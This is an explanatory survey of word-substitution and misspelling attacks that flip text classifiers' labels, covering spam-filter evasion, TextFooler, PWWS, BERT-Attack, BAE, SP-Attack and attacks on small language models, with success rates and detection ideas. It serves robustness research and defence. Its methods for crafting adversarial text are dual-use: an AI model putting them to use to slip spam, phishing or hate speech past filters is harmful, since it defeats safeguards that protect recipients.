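# Word-substitution attacks on text classifiers and the unnatural words they leave behind

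## What these attacks are and what the altered text must satisfy

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. A word-substitution attack starts with a text that the program labels correctly and replaces a few words with supposed synonyms until the label changes. The altered text should still read the same to a person. In one example from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), an attack on a news-topic classifier replaced "Congress" with "Senate" and "final" with "ultimate". A character-level attack instead inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces letters within words. The program under attack is called the victim classifier, and an altered text that it mislabels is called an adversarial example.

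Few words have a synonym that can replace them in every sentence, so substitutions tend to leave unnatural tokens. These are words or word fragments that are ungrammatical, out of context or unusually rare where they appear. A reader or a purpose-built program may detect them.

### Spam filters came first

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the field to 2004. That year Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few changes to an email could get it past a linear spam filter (one that adds up a weight for each word) while the message stayed readable. Spammers already did this by hand, misspelling incriminating words or padding the message with words typical of legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek set out to measure the effect of such padding in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*.

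The Bayesian filters of those years are about the simplest text classifiers there are. Such a filter counts how often each word *w* has turned up in spam and in legitimate mail ("ham"), and computes a spam probability for the word:

$$P_{spam}(w) = \frac{n_{spam}(w)/n_{spam}}{n_{spam}(w)/n_{spam} + n_{ham}(w)/n_{ham}}$$

Here $n_{spam}(w)$ and $n_{ham}(w)$ are the spam and ham counts for the word $w$, and $n_{spam}$ and $n_{ham}$ are the totals. Bayes' theorem then combines the values for all the words into one probability for the message. Two synonyms have separate counts, so one can be a much weaker sign of spam than the other.

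In *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*, Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues automated the replacement of suspicious words with synonyms. They looked up each word in WordNet, a lexical database that groups words into sets of synonyms, with one set for each sense. "Car" belongs to five sets; one holds "automobile", and another describes the cabin of a lift. Another program guessed which sense the word had in the email, and the attack chose a replacement with a lower spam probability. On 100 spam messages from May 2007, word swaps alone raised the number that got past a filter called DSPAM from 25 to 53. The swaps also produced "nexus" for "link", "locomote" for "go", and "weight passing results" for "weight loss results". Karlberger and colleagues suggested that a spammer could generate several versions and have a person pick the ones that sounded reasonable.

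Defenders had learned to use a message's disguise to detect spam. *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes filters that removed stray punctuation and bogus formatting tags from a message before scanning it, and counted them as additional evidence of spam.

### From words to a probability

Interest in the subject widened after 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues fooled image-recognition networks with changes too small for a person to see. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to a network that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. This network turns words into a label in the usual way. A dictionary assigns a whole number to each of 10,000 frequent words and one shared number to all other words. Each number points to a list of 128 coordinates, called the word's embedding, and from then on the network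 computes only with coordinates. A recurrent layer processes the words in order, carrying information from one to the next. Another layer averages the results, and a final step, the softmax, turns the average into a probability for each label. The more probable label is the network's output.

Newer classifiers, such as those built on the language model BERT, follow broadly the same steps but start from subword pieces. A common word has its own embedding, while a rare or misspelt one is split into several fragments, each with its own embedding. The network can therefore represent any word, but an unusual word becomes an unusual string of fragments. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) divides such a classifier into a feature extractor, which condenses the whole text into one list of numbers, and a linear layer, which turns those numbers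 into a label.

An attacker can shift each pixel value in an image by a tiny amount. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes images as a continuous domain, where gradient methods apply directly. Text cannot be changed this gradually, because the smallest possible edit is one character and the smallest substitution is one word, and a reader can see either. Papernot and colleagues could compute how each coordinate of a word's embedding should move, but the set of real words is finite, and a slightly shifted embedding is generally not the embedding of any word.

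Papernot and colleagues used an approximate method. For a given word in the review, they calculated the direction in which its embedding would have to move to lower the probability of the current label. They then replaced the word with the dictionary word that lay closest to that direction, and repeated this with other words until the label changed. This took an average of 9 changed words in a 71-word review and worked on all 2,000 reviews. However, the network had been trained on these reviews, and its accuracy on new ones was only 78% before any attack. One negative review became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", with "Excellent" replacing "I". The altered review still reads as negative, but it is ungrammatical, a problem they left to future work.

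### The definition and its gap

Yoo and colleagues give a definition that covers most of what came later. Let *F* be the victim classifier, *F\** the label that a human reader would give, *x* the original text and *x′* the altered one. Then *x′* is an adversarial example if

$$F^*(x) = F(x) \neq F(x') \quad \text{and} \quad C_i(x, x') = 1 \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, c$$

The first part means that the reader and the classifier agree on the original's label, and that the classifier gives the altered text a different one. Each $C_i$ is a constraint, an automatic test that returns 1 if *x′* is close enough to *x* in some respect and 0 otherwise. Each word of the original has a candidate set of replacements, and the attack searches these sets for substitutions that change the classifier's label while every constraint still returns 1. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified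 texts on which this search succeeds.

The formula omits *F\*(x′)*, the label a reader would give to the altered text, and nothing in its first part requires that label to stay the same. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) gives a clear example. If "good" is changed to "bad" in "this was a good movie", a classifier should change its label, but without constraints the definition would count this as a successful attack. How much a success rate means therefore depends on how well the constraints approximate a reader's judgment.

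### What the attacker can observe

The earliest work on evading classifiers assumed that the attacker knew the classifier perfectly. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and studied how an attacker might learn enough about the classifier to attack it. An attack is now called white-box if it assumes full knowledge of the classifier and black-box if it doesn't.

A white-box attacker has the classifier's parameters and can compute gradients, that is, how fast the classifier's error (its loss, *J*) changes with each part of the input. Ebrahimi and colleagues used this to estimate what any single swap would do. If a swap turns off the input for symbol *a* and turns on the input for symbol *b*, the loss changes by roughly

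$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_a}$$

One run of the network forwards and one backwards is enough to rank every possible swap.

A black-box attacker can only submit texts and look at the output, which may be a bare label or a label with a probability. NIST regards these attacks as the most practical because they use the same interface as any customer. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.80 after a word is swapped, the attacker can tell that the swap helped even though the label is unchanged. A bare label doesn't show this. TextFooler and BAE, two word-substitution attacks that *destroR* (2025) lists as standard baselines, need only queries. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge of the target, such as the network's architecture but not its parameters. An attacker with limited access to the target can also train a surrogate classifier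 on similar data, attack that, and try the resulting texts on the target. Biggio and Roli describe this procedure as common.

Whether or not an attack uses gradients, only the classifier's output guides its search towards a new label. Any pressure to keep the altered text natural English comes from the candidate sets and the constraints.

### Meaning, grammar, overlap, suspicion

Changes to a text are always visible, unlike some changes to an image, so a text attack needs a standard other than invisibility. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the standards in use into four kinds and illustrates them with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Semantics requires the meaning to survive, which rules out "a winter's day". Grammaticality rules out "Shall I compares thee". Overlap limits how many characters may differ,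 which rules out heavy misspelling such as "5umm3r's". Non-suspicion requires the text to appear unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and arguably the grammar, but a reader who knows the period will suspect tampering.

An attacker's purpose determines which of these requirements matter. A student who wants a copied essay to get past a plagiarism checker needs good grammar. People who download a pirated document know that someone has altered it and do not mind, as long as they can understand it. Suspicion also depends on the setting, since a sentence that would pass in a small child's homework may stand out in an academic paper.

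A substitution that preserves a text's meaning can still change its correct label. Morris and colleagues mention a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" has this effect. A substitution can also change the meaning without changing the correct label, as when "Senate" becomes "Congress" in a story classified by news topic.

For this reason it helps to separate two properties, as *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) does. An altered text is valid if people still give it the label of the original, and natural if it reads as something a person wrote. For example, a mildly positive restaurant review might say "The staff were relaxed all evening." Replacing "relaxed" with "lax" makes the text invalid. The sentence is still natural, but it is now a complaint, so a classifier that switches to "negative"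 has made no mistake. Replacing "evening" with "eventide" instead keeps the text valid but makes it unnatural, because the review is as positive as before but hardly anyone writes like that.

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that if an attacker's text must also work on people, it has to be both valid and natural. Hate speech fails if nobody perceives it as hateful, and a phishing email fails if its English is so awkward that the recipient deletes it. They surveyed 378 people and found that existing attacks often fail to meet one requirement or the other. A defender may not need to stop an invalid text, because the classifier's new label can be correct. When a text is valid but unnatural, the classifier has made a real error, but the odd word may help the defender detect the attack.

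### Tools that stand in for a reader

An attack may try thousands of substitutions, too many for a panel of readers to check each one, so attacks rely on a few proxies for human judgment.

Word embeddings supply the most common one. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings *u* and *v* is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training tends to put words close together if they occur in similar surroundings, and this is a poor guide to synonymy, because "good" and "bad" occur in much the same surroundings. Counter-fitted embeddings repair some of the damage: their makers adjusted the coordinates to pull known synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Many attacks draw their candidate sets from the nearest neighbours in this adjusted space. A word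 still has only one position there, however many senses it has. WordNet does keep senses apart, but then the attack has to pick the right one, and "passing" for "loss" is what a wrong pick looks like.

A sentence encoder represents a whole sentence as one vector, so the cosine between the vectors for the original and altered text can be used to test whether the meaning is preserved. TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, whose scores have a decent correlation (0.78) with the similarity ratings in a standard benchmark. However, the benchmark does not consist of texts that a search has selected because they pass the test. The test also needs a minimum cosine, which Morris and colleagues argue can only be set using human ratings.

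An attack can take its candidate replacements from a masked language model such as BERT, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. These candidates usually read fluently in the sentence, but they may change its meaning. For example, "wonderful" and "terrible" both fit in "The film was ___".

Perplexity measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of *N* words it is

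$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each word after the ones before it. An out-of-place word pushes the figure up. So do slang, unfamiliar names and honest typing errors, which limits its use as an alarm. Yoo and colleagues computed it with the language model GPT-2 to see whether it separates altered texts from clean ones.

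### Accident or price

The odd words have two possible explanations. They may come from flaws in particular attacks, such as a carelessly set threshold or a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, which better tools could fix. Or they may be a consequence of changing a label by substitution. On this second view, the classifier handles ordinary synonyms well enough because they were common in its training data, and mainly rare or ill-fitting words change the label. An attack that avoided such words would have few ways left to change the label.

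Some early results support the second view. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, the same part of speech and no changes to function words, they could build only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints until people judged the results better, and the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Neither result settles the matter, because some attacks still succeeded in both cases and a strict test also rejects good substitutions.

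Whether the oddness is an accident matters for detection. A detector can look for rare words or high perplexity in the text without consulting the victim classifier. It can also examine the classifier's response, for instance by masking a suspicious word and checking whether the probability swings back. If the oddness is an accident, a more careful attacker can remove the trace in the wording, and a detector would have to rely on the classifier's response.

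## Attack experiments with word substitution

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers published five word-substitution attacks that became standard tests: the genetic attack, PWWS, TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE. They mostly targeted classifiers based on BERT or on the smaller networks that came before it. Newer papers still use these attacks, partly for convenience. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tested a new defence against TextFooler and PWWS because TextAttack, an open-source toolkit for running such attacks, has little support for methods later than 2021.

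Most of these attacks go through the same four steps:

1. Rank the words of the text by how much each contributes to the classifier's current label.
2. Build a candidate set of replacements for the highest-ranked word.
3. Discard the candidates that fail a constraint, such as a minimum similarity in meaning.
4. Try the remaining candidates on the classifier, keep the one that most lowers the probability of the current label, and move to the next word until the label changes.

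The five attacks differ mostly in where they get their candidates and how strictly they filter them.

### TextFooler step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, presented TextFooler as a simple baseline. It needs the classifier's probabilities as well as its labels. To rank the words, it deletes each one in turn and queries the classifier again. Let $F_Y(X)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to label $Y$ for the text $X$, and let $X_{\setminus w}$ be the text without the word $w$. If the label is still $Y$ after the deletion, the importance of $w$ is the fall in probability:

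$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

If the deletion alone changes the label to another one, $\bar{Y}$, the rise in the new label's probability counts as well:

$$I_w = \big(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})\big) + \big(F_{\bar{Y}}(X_{\setminus w}) - F_{\bar{Y}}(X)\big)$$

Suppose a classifier calls a review negative with probability 0.95. A word whose deletion lowers this to 0.70 has an importance of 0.25. If deleting a word lowers it to 0.40, the label changes to positive with probability 0.60, and the word's importance is 1.10, the sum of the 0.55 drop for "negative" and the 0.55 rise for "positive". Words whose deletion changes the label therefore rank highest. TextFooler then removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.

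For each remaining word, in order of importance, the attack looks up the 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embedding space. Jin and colleagues required a cosine similarity above 0.7 between the original word and its replacement. The attack then uses a part-of-speech tagger to discard candidates of a different word class. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and uses the Universal Sentence Encoder to check that the sentence's meaning stays close enough to the original.

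TextFooler chooses greedily among the remaining candidates. If any of them changes the classifier's label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. If none does, it picks the one that most lowers the probability of the current label, if any lowers it, and moves on to the next word. It never revisits a word. The attack fails if it runs out of words before the label changes.

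In one published example, a recurrent network that labels film reviews classified the sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality" as negative. TextFooler changed it to "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality", which the network classified as positive.

The probabilities in this example are invented. The network initially gives "negative" a probability of 0.90. Deleting "contrived" lowers that probability more than deleting any other word, so the attack starts there. No neighbour of "contrived" changes the label, but "engineered" lowers the probability to 0.68, so the attack keeps it. Replacing "situations" with "circumstances" then lowers it to 0.56. Two candidates for "totally" bring it below 0.50. The attack chooses "fully", which alters the sentence less, and stops.

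Three of the twelve words have changed, and two of the changes are nearly harmless. The change from "contrived" to "engineered" matters more. Both words describe things made by design, which is presumably why they are close together in the embedding space, but in a film review "contrived" is a criticism and "engineered" hardly is. The sentence still reads as negative because it describes the characters as estranged from reality, so the classifier has made a real error. The text also now contains the phrase "impossibly engineered circumstances", which few reviewers would write.

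TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5% on AG News, a collection of short news items with four topic labels, and from 97.0% to 6.6% on Yelp, a collection of customer reviews labelled positive or negative. The attack needed an average of 357 queries per news item and 827 per review.

The sentence-similarity test did little to limit TextFooler. On MR, a set of single sentences from film reviews, BERT's accuracy under attack was 11.5% with the test and 6.2% without it. The test did remove some bad candidates. For example, the attack changed "melrose place" to "melrose mise" without the test and to "melrose spot" with it. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, found one reason the test was so weak. TextFooler changes one word at a time and compares each new version with the one just before it, so a text can pass every comparison and still end up very different from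 the original. When they made the attack compare each version with the original instead, at the same threshold, its success rate on AG News fell from 85% to 25%.

### Four other ways to pick the words

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues introduced the genetic attack, the oldest of the five, in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018). It keeps a population of altered versions of the text and has no ranking step. To make a new version, it picks two existing ones, favouring those for which the new label already has a high probability, and takes each word from one or the other at random. It then replaces a randomly chosen word in the new version with a near neighbour. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) notes that these neighbours, like TextFooler's, come from counter-fitted embeddings. A language model removes neighbours that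 fit badly with the surrounding words.

Breeding lets the genetic attack drop an earlier substitution that turned out to be useless, which TextFooler can't do. But because the genetic attack chooses words at random, it spreads changes over the text. Jin and colleagues compared the two attacks against a recurrent network on long film reviews from the website IMDB. The genetic attack succeeded on 97.0% of the texts and changed 14.7% of the words, while TextFooler succeeded on 99.7% and changed 5.1%.

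PWWS, short for "probability weighted word saliency", takes its candidates from WordNet. Ren, Deng and colleagues published it in 2019 in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. Their attack ranks words by two quantities multiplied together. The saliency $S_i$ of word *i* is the fall in the current label's probability when a placeholder for an unknown word takes its place. The gain $\Delta P_i$ is the fall in probability when the most damaging synonym takes its place. The score is

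$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{S_j}} \cdot \Delta P_i$$

where the fraction is the softmax of the saliencies. The attack replaces words in descending order of $H_i$ until the label changes.

Suppose a text has two replaceable words. The first has a saliency of 0.30, but its best synonym gains only 0.05. The second has a saliency of 0.10 and a synonym that gains 0.40. The softmax weights are 0.55 and 0.45, so the scores are about 0.03 and 0.18, and PWWS starts with the second word. TextFooler ranks words only by the effect of deleting them, so it would probably start with the first and gain little. The gain dominates the PWWS score because saliencies are differences between probabilities and can't differ by more than 1, so one softmax weight can be at most *e*, or about 2.7, times another.

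PWWS has no further constraints, so nothing checks whether a synonym belongs to the sense in use.

BERT-Attack and BAE, both from 2020, replace the synonym list with a masked language model. In BERT-Attack, by Li, Ma and colleagues, BERT generates 48 candidate replacements for each important word. The attack may replace up to 40% of the words, and its limit on sentence-encoder similarity is very loose, with a minimum cosine of 0.2. BAE, by Garg and Ramakrishnan, considers the model's top 50 candidates and requires a cosine of at least 0.936.

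### Why a fluent word can be the opposite word

For a word *w* at position *i*, a masked language model estimates

$$p(w \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}, w_{i+1}, \dots, w_n)$$

The original word $w_i$ does not occur in this expression, so the candidates do not depend on it. If an attack hides the adjective in "Today was a good day" and in "Today was a bad day", the model receives the same input both times and returns the same list of candidates, with "good" and "bad" both near the top.

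BAE hides the word in this way. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) says BERT-Attack does too, but Li and colleagues' original design keeps the word in the sentence while BERT makes its predictions. This makes the candidates more similar to the original word, but doesn't guarantee that they are synonyms.

Only the sentence encoder can therefore guard against reversed meanings, but a single word has a limited effect on the vector for a whole sentence. To check how many of the successes depended on words that were not even loosely similar to the originals, Hauser and colleagues allowed only replacements with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word in the counter-fitted space. BAE's success rate on AG News dropped from 14% to 0.3%, and BERT-Attack's from 79% to 21%.

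### Success rates on the same classifier

Published success rates are hard to compare because each team chose its own victim models, texts and thresholds. Hauser and colleagues ran four of the attacks under the same conditions. They trained BERT on AG News and on Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words, then attacked 1,000 test texts from each set. BERT's accuracy before the attacks was 94.6% on AG News and 97.3% on Yelp. They used TextAttack's versions of the attacks, in which TextFooler's minimum word similarity is 0.5 rather than 0.7.

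| Attack | Candidates | Minimum sentence cosine | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours | 0.878 | 84.99% | 90.47% |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | none | 64.95% | 92.23% |
| BERT-Attack | 48 proposals from BERT | 0.2 | 79.43% | 93.47% |
| BAE | 50 proposals from BERT | 0.936 | 14.27% | 31.50% |

BERT-Attack and BAE are otherwise similar, so the gap between 79% and 14% comes largely from the threshold. TextFooler's threshold is nominally almost as strict as BAE's but much looser in practice, because TextFooler compares each new version of the text with the previous one. Topics were somewhat harder to change than sentiment, especially for PWWS. A news item about a football match contains many words that point to sport, while the sentiment of a short review may depend on two or three words.

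These figures for TextFooler agree with those in the paper that introduced it. Accuracy on AG News fell from 94.2% to 12.5%, so about 87% of the correctly labelled texts changed label. The Yelp figures give 93%.

Hauser and colleagues measured the share of words changed for TextFooler only. In adversarial examples built from the training texts, it was 24% on AG News and 16% on Yelp. Jin and colleagues had found 22% and 14% on test texts. An AG News item has 43 words on average, so a typical success replaced nine or ten of them. Each replacement adds a risk of changing the meaning or breaking the grammar, and Hauser and colleagues estimate that at most about 4% of any attack's successes kept the original meaning throughout.

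The high success rates also depend on the attacker being able to send as many queries as the search requires. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, allowed TextFooler only 100 queries per text against BERT. It then succeeded on 47% of MR sentences, 19% of AG News items, 15% of Yelp reviews and 7% of IMDB reviews. Success fell as the texts got longer, as one would expect, because longer texts take more queries to attack. In Jin and colleagues' runs without a query limit, the average attack took 166 queries on MR and 1,134 on IMDB. For a long review, 100 queries may not even be enough to complete the ranking step.

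### Why the label gives way

A few near-synonyms can defeat a BERT-based classifier that labels over 90% of new texts correctly, partly because its decision often depends on a small number of words. Jin and colleagues tested this by removing the step in which TextFooler ranks words by importance. When the attack replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3% on MR and from 12.5% to 80.8% on AG News. Replacing most words has little effect, so the attack needs the ranking to find the words that influence the decision.

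*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that searches for a "pivot set", a small group of words that, when left in place, keeps the classifier's label the same in at least 85% of trials, even when random other words are blanked out. In the film-review fragment "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the word "great" alone fell just short of that level, but "great" and "character" together reached it. The 85% is a rough estimate because the number of trials was small, but the result still suggests that a label may depend on only a few words in a sentence.

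These words tend to be typical of the label in the training data. Hauser and colleagues counted how often each word occurred under each label in that data. On AG News, 67% of the words that TextFooler replaced had their highest relative frequency under the text's true topic, compared with 25% of the words it inserted. Chance would also give 25% with four topics, so on average the replacements didn't indicate the true topic. The figure was 16% for PWWS and 9% for BAE, so their replacements leaned towards a wrong topic. Hauser and colleagues remark that it would be no surprise if such words fooled a classifier that only counts words. The Bayesian spam filters of the 2000s had the same weakness, and BERT still has some of it, even though it is sensitive to context.

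Rare words are the other part of the explanation. The words that TextFooler removed from AG News texts had occurred a median of 736 times in the training data, and their replacements a median of 18 times. A classifier therefore has few examples from which to learn how a replacement relates to the labels. If a neutral word occurs four times in a training set with two equally common labels, there is a one-in-eight chance that all four occurrences fall under the same label, and a classifier could easily learn to treat the word as a sign of that label. Such a coincidence is practically impossible for a neutral word that occurs 700 times. BERT has learned something about rare words from its general training on large amounts of text, so the problem is milder than for a model trained from scratch, but only the labelled examples connect a word with a label.

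An attack triggers these errors far more often than ordinary text does, because it tries every candidate replacement for a word and keeps the most damaging one. If each candidate independently has a 2% chance of causing a misclassification, the chance that at least one of 50 does so is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64%.

If the errors are accidents of one classifier's training, another classifier should not share them. Jin and colleagues took the altered IMDB reviews that had fooled one of three networks and gave them to the other two, which still labelled 75% to 90% of them correctly. If the substitutions had reversed the reviews' sentiment, the other networks should have changed their labels too. Accuracy was lower, 49% to 68%, on altered sentence pairs where the classifier must decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Those sentences are about eight words long, so a replacement is more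 likely to change the correct answer, but weaknesses shared by the networks would also lower accuracy.

Hauser and colleagues tested this more directly by retraining BERT on the original texts plus altered copies, which they made without running any attack. In the copies, random neighbours from the counter-fitted space replaced up to 40% of the words, chosen from those that mattered most to the label. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 52% on AG News and from 90% to 30% on Yelp, while accuracy on unaltered texts barely changed. Much of the attack's success had evidently come from words that were rare in the classifier's training data. The remaining 52% on AG News shows that rare words don't explain all of it. BERT-Attack also supports this, since its replacements on AG News were fairly ordinary words, with a median of 344 training occurrences, and it succeeded almost as often as TextFooler,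 although it had more freedom to change the meaning.

These results bear on whether the attacks need odd wording to succeed or only happen to produce it. TextFooler, which must stay close to the original word's meaning, succeeded mostly by using rare words. BERT-Attack could use common words because its constraints did little to preserve meaning. Neither result rules out substitutions that are common, natural and faithful to the original meaning, but the unrestricted attacks did not rely on them.

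### Changing a single word

Attacks that change nine or ten words give a detector many substitutions to find. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) reports that many successful attacks change only one. Against BERT, 17% of TextFooler's adversarial examples on AG News and 49% on MR differed from the original in one word. For BAE, the shares were 36% and 67%. The same words also kept appearing. For example, adding "online" to business stories repeatedly made the classifier label them as technology.

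Xu and colleagues then measured how much any single word can do. For a word *w*, they define the flip capability $\kappa(w)$ as the share of correctly labelled texts whose label changes when *w* replaces some word, at whichever position works. Robustness, $\rho$, is the share of all pairs of a text and a vocabulary word for which no position works. The two are linked by

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{w \in V} \kappa(w)$$

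where $|V|$ is the number of words in the vocabulary, about 30,000 here. Trying every word at every position took 197 hours of graphics-processor time for AG News and 115 for MR. The result was a $\rho$ of 90.9% and 83.8%, so the average word could change the label of about 9% of the news items and 16% of the film-review sentences. Almost every word had some effect: 95% of the vocabulary could change at least 6.5% of the news items and 12.4% of the review sentences. The most powerful 0.1%, about 30 words, could change 39% and 49% of them.

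These counts are made without regard to meaning or grammar, so they include substitutions that change the correct label. They also include cases where a word has an effect only because it replaces the one word the label depended on, since each word can be substituted at every position. This may explain much of the small effect that nearly all ordinary words have. It can't explain the top 30, because every word has the same chance of replacing an important one. The top 30 words must themselves move the classifier towards another label.

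Xu and colleagues turned this into a usable attack, SP-Attack, which tries the 50 words with the highest flip capability at every position and chooses among the successful substitutions by sentence similarity and perplexity. With one substitution per text, it changed the label of 83% of the AG News texts and 94% of the MR sentences. In the same experiment, TextFooler reached 65% and 72% with no limit on the number of substitutions. Its AG News rate was lower than in Hauser and colleagues' runs, perhaps because Xu and colleagues counted a success only if the altered text kept a sentence cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original.

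SP-Attack needs the classifier's gradients to find its 50 words without the brute-force search. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could compute the list and leak it to people without access to the gradients. Since the altered text has only one word that might look strange, a perplexity score for the whole text may hardly change. But an attacker who reuses the same 50 words gives the defender a short list to look for. Retraining on single-word substitutions lowered SP-Attack's success rate on AG News from 83% to 34%, but on MR it still succeeded 62% of the time.

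### Large language models as classifiers

The five attacks predate the use of large language models for classification. Such a model receives an instruction and then the text. The instruction might be to answer 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. These models differ from BERT in ways that might affect the attacks, since they have trained on far more text, so fewer words should be rare to them, and they often return only an answer, without the probabilities that TextFooler and PWWS need to rank words.

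*Confidence Elicitation* (2025) asks the model how confident it is when the attacker cannot see its probabilities. The stated confidence is only approximate, but the attack can use it to track the effect of each substitution, much as TextFooler uses real probabilities. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the attack succeeded more often when it could change more words and try more synonyms for each.

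Liu and colleagues avoided the problem in another way. They built altered texts against four smaller networks, which served as surrogate classifiers, and then tried up to ten versions of each text on the real target. One of the methods they tested runs TextFooler on the surrogates. Their own method, SEP-Attack, gives the surrogates many weightings to produce varied candidates. It replaces more words than its limit allows, then restores the original words where the replacements contribute least. The table gives the success rates, with BERT for comparison.

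| Victim | TextFooler on surrogates, AG News | TextFooler on surrogates, Yelp | SEP-Attack, AG News | SEP-Attack, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.7% | 27.5% | 58.8% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.3% | 9.1% | 38.7% | 65.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.5% | 16.8% | 41.6% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.8% | 16.3% | 32.3% | 64.4% |

TextFooler succeeded 9% to 17% of the time on the language models, compared with 85% to 90% on BERT in earlier tests, but most of this drop comes from the indirect method. Texts made on surrogates did poorly against BERT too, and on AG News the language models were hardly more resistant than BERT. SEP-Attack gives a fairer comparison because it works well enough for differences to show. Its success rate was 17 to 29 percentage points lower on the language models than on BERT, but it still changed about two-thirds of their labels on Yelp. Even this gap may overstate the language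 models' resistance, because two of the four surrogates, RoBERTa and ALBERT, are close relatives of BERT, and altered texts can be expected to transfer better within a family.

Liang and colleagues attacked small language models directly, with 100 queries per text and access to nothing but the label. Their candidates were again the 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours. PivotAttack, the strongest of the eight attacks in most of these tests, had these success rates on Yelp and MR:

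| Victim | Accuracy before attack, Yelp | Success on Yelp | Accuracy before attack, MR | Success on MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 96.5% | 9.7% | 85.0% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B, instructions only | 81.7% | 39.8% | 71.5% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions only | 89.0% | 16.1% | 79.7% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained on the task | 98.3% | 3.9% | 97.0% | 32.1% |

Here training on the task made more difference than the type of model. On Yelp, Qwen2.5 was easier to fool than BERT when it worked from instructions alone, but harder after training on labelled examples. A less accurate model labels more texts correctly by only a narrow margin, and a small change is enough to flip those labels. An extreme case is a set of Yahoo questions with ten topic labels, on which PivotAttack reached a 94% success rate against Qwen2.5 working from instructions alone. However, the model had labelled only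 24% of the questions correctly before the attack.

Neither team ran TextFooler or its contemporaries directly against a language model with unlimited queries, so their results include no exact counterpart to the 85% and 90% rates that Hauser and colleagues measured on BERT. Those rates hold for a BERT classifier trained on one dataset, with loose constraints and an attacker willing to make many queries, and they fall even on BERT when any of these conditions changes. Substitution attacks still work on language models of up to 8 billion parameters and on GPT-3.5, but these models are small or old, so the results are weak evidence of how often the attacks would succeed on the much larger models that came later.

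## Attack experiments with misspellings and single characters

A character-level attack only has to misspell a word, rather than find another word that roughly fits. People easily recognize "beuatiful" as "beautiful", but one wrong letter can affect a classifier more than replacing the whole word. This is because a synonym usually has an embedding near the original's, while a misspelling may have no embedding of its own.

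### How one letter hides a word

A word-level classifier gives the same "unknown" embedding to every word outside its dictionary, including nearly every misspelling. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues point out in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) that seven letters can form about eight billion strings, while a dictionary often holds no more than 50,000 words. A random edit therefore seldom produces another dictionary word, so misspelling a word has much the same effect as deleting it.

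BERT and other subword classifiers break an unfamiliar word into pieces instead. BERT's tokeniser, the program that does this, takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches what remains, until it reaches the end. Suppose the vocabulary holds "beautiful" as a whole word and also the pieces "be", "ua", "ti" and "ful", with nothing longer that fits the misspelling. The tokeniser then gives this result:

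| Word | Pieces |
|---|---|
| beautiful | beautiful |
| beuatiful | be + ua + ti + ful |

The network receives four embeddings in place of one, and none of them has much to do with beauty.

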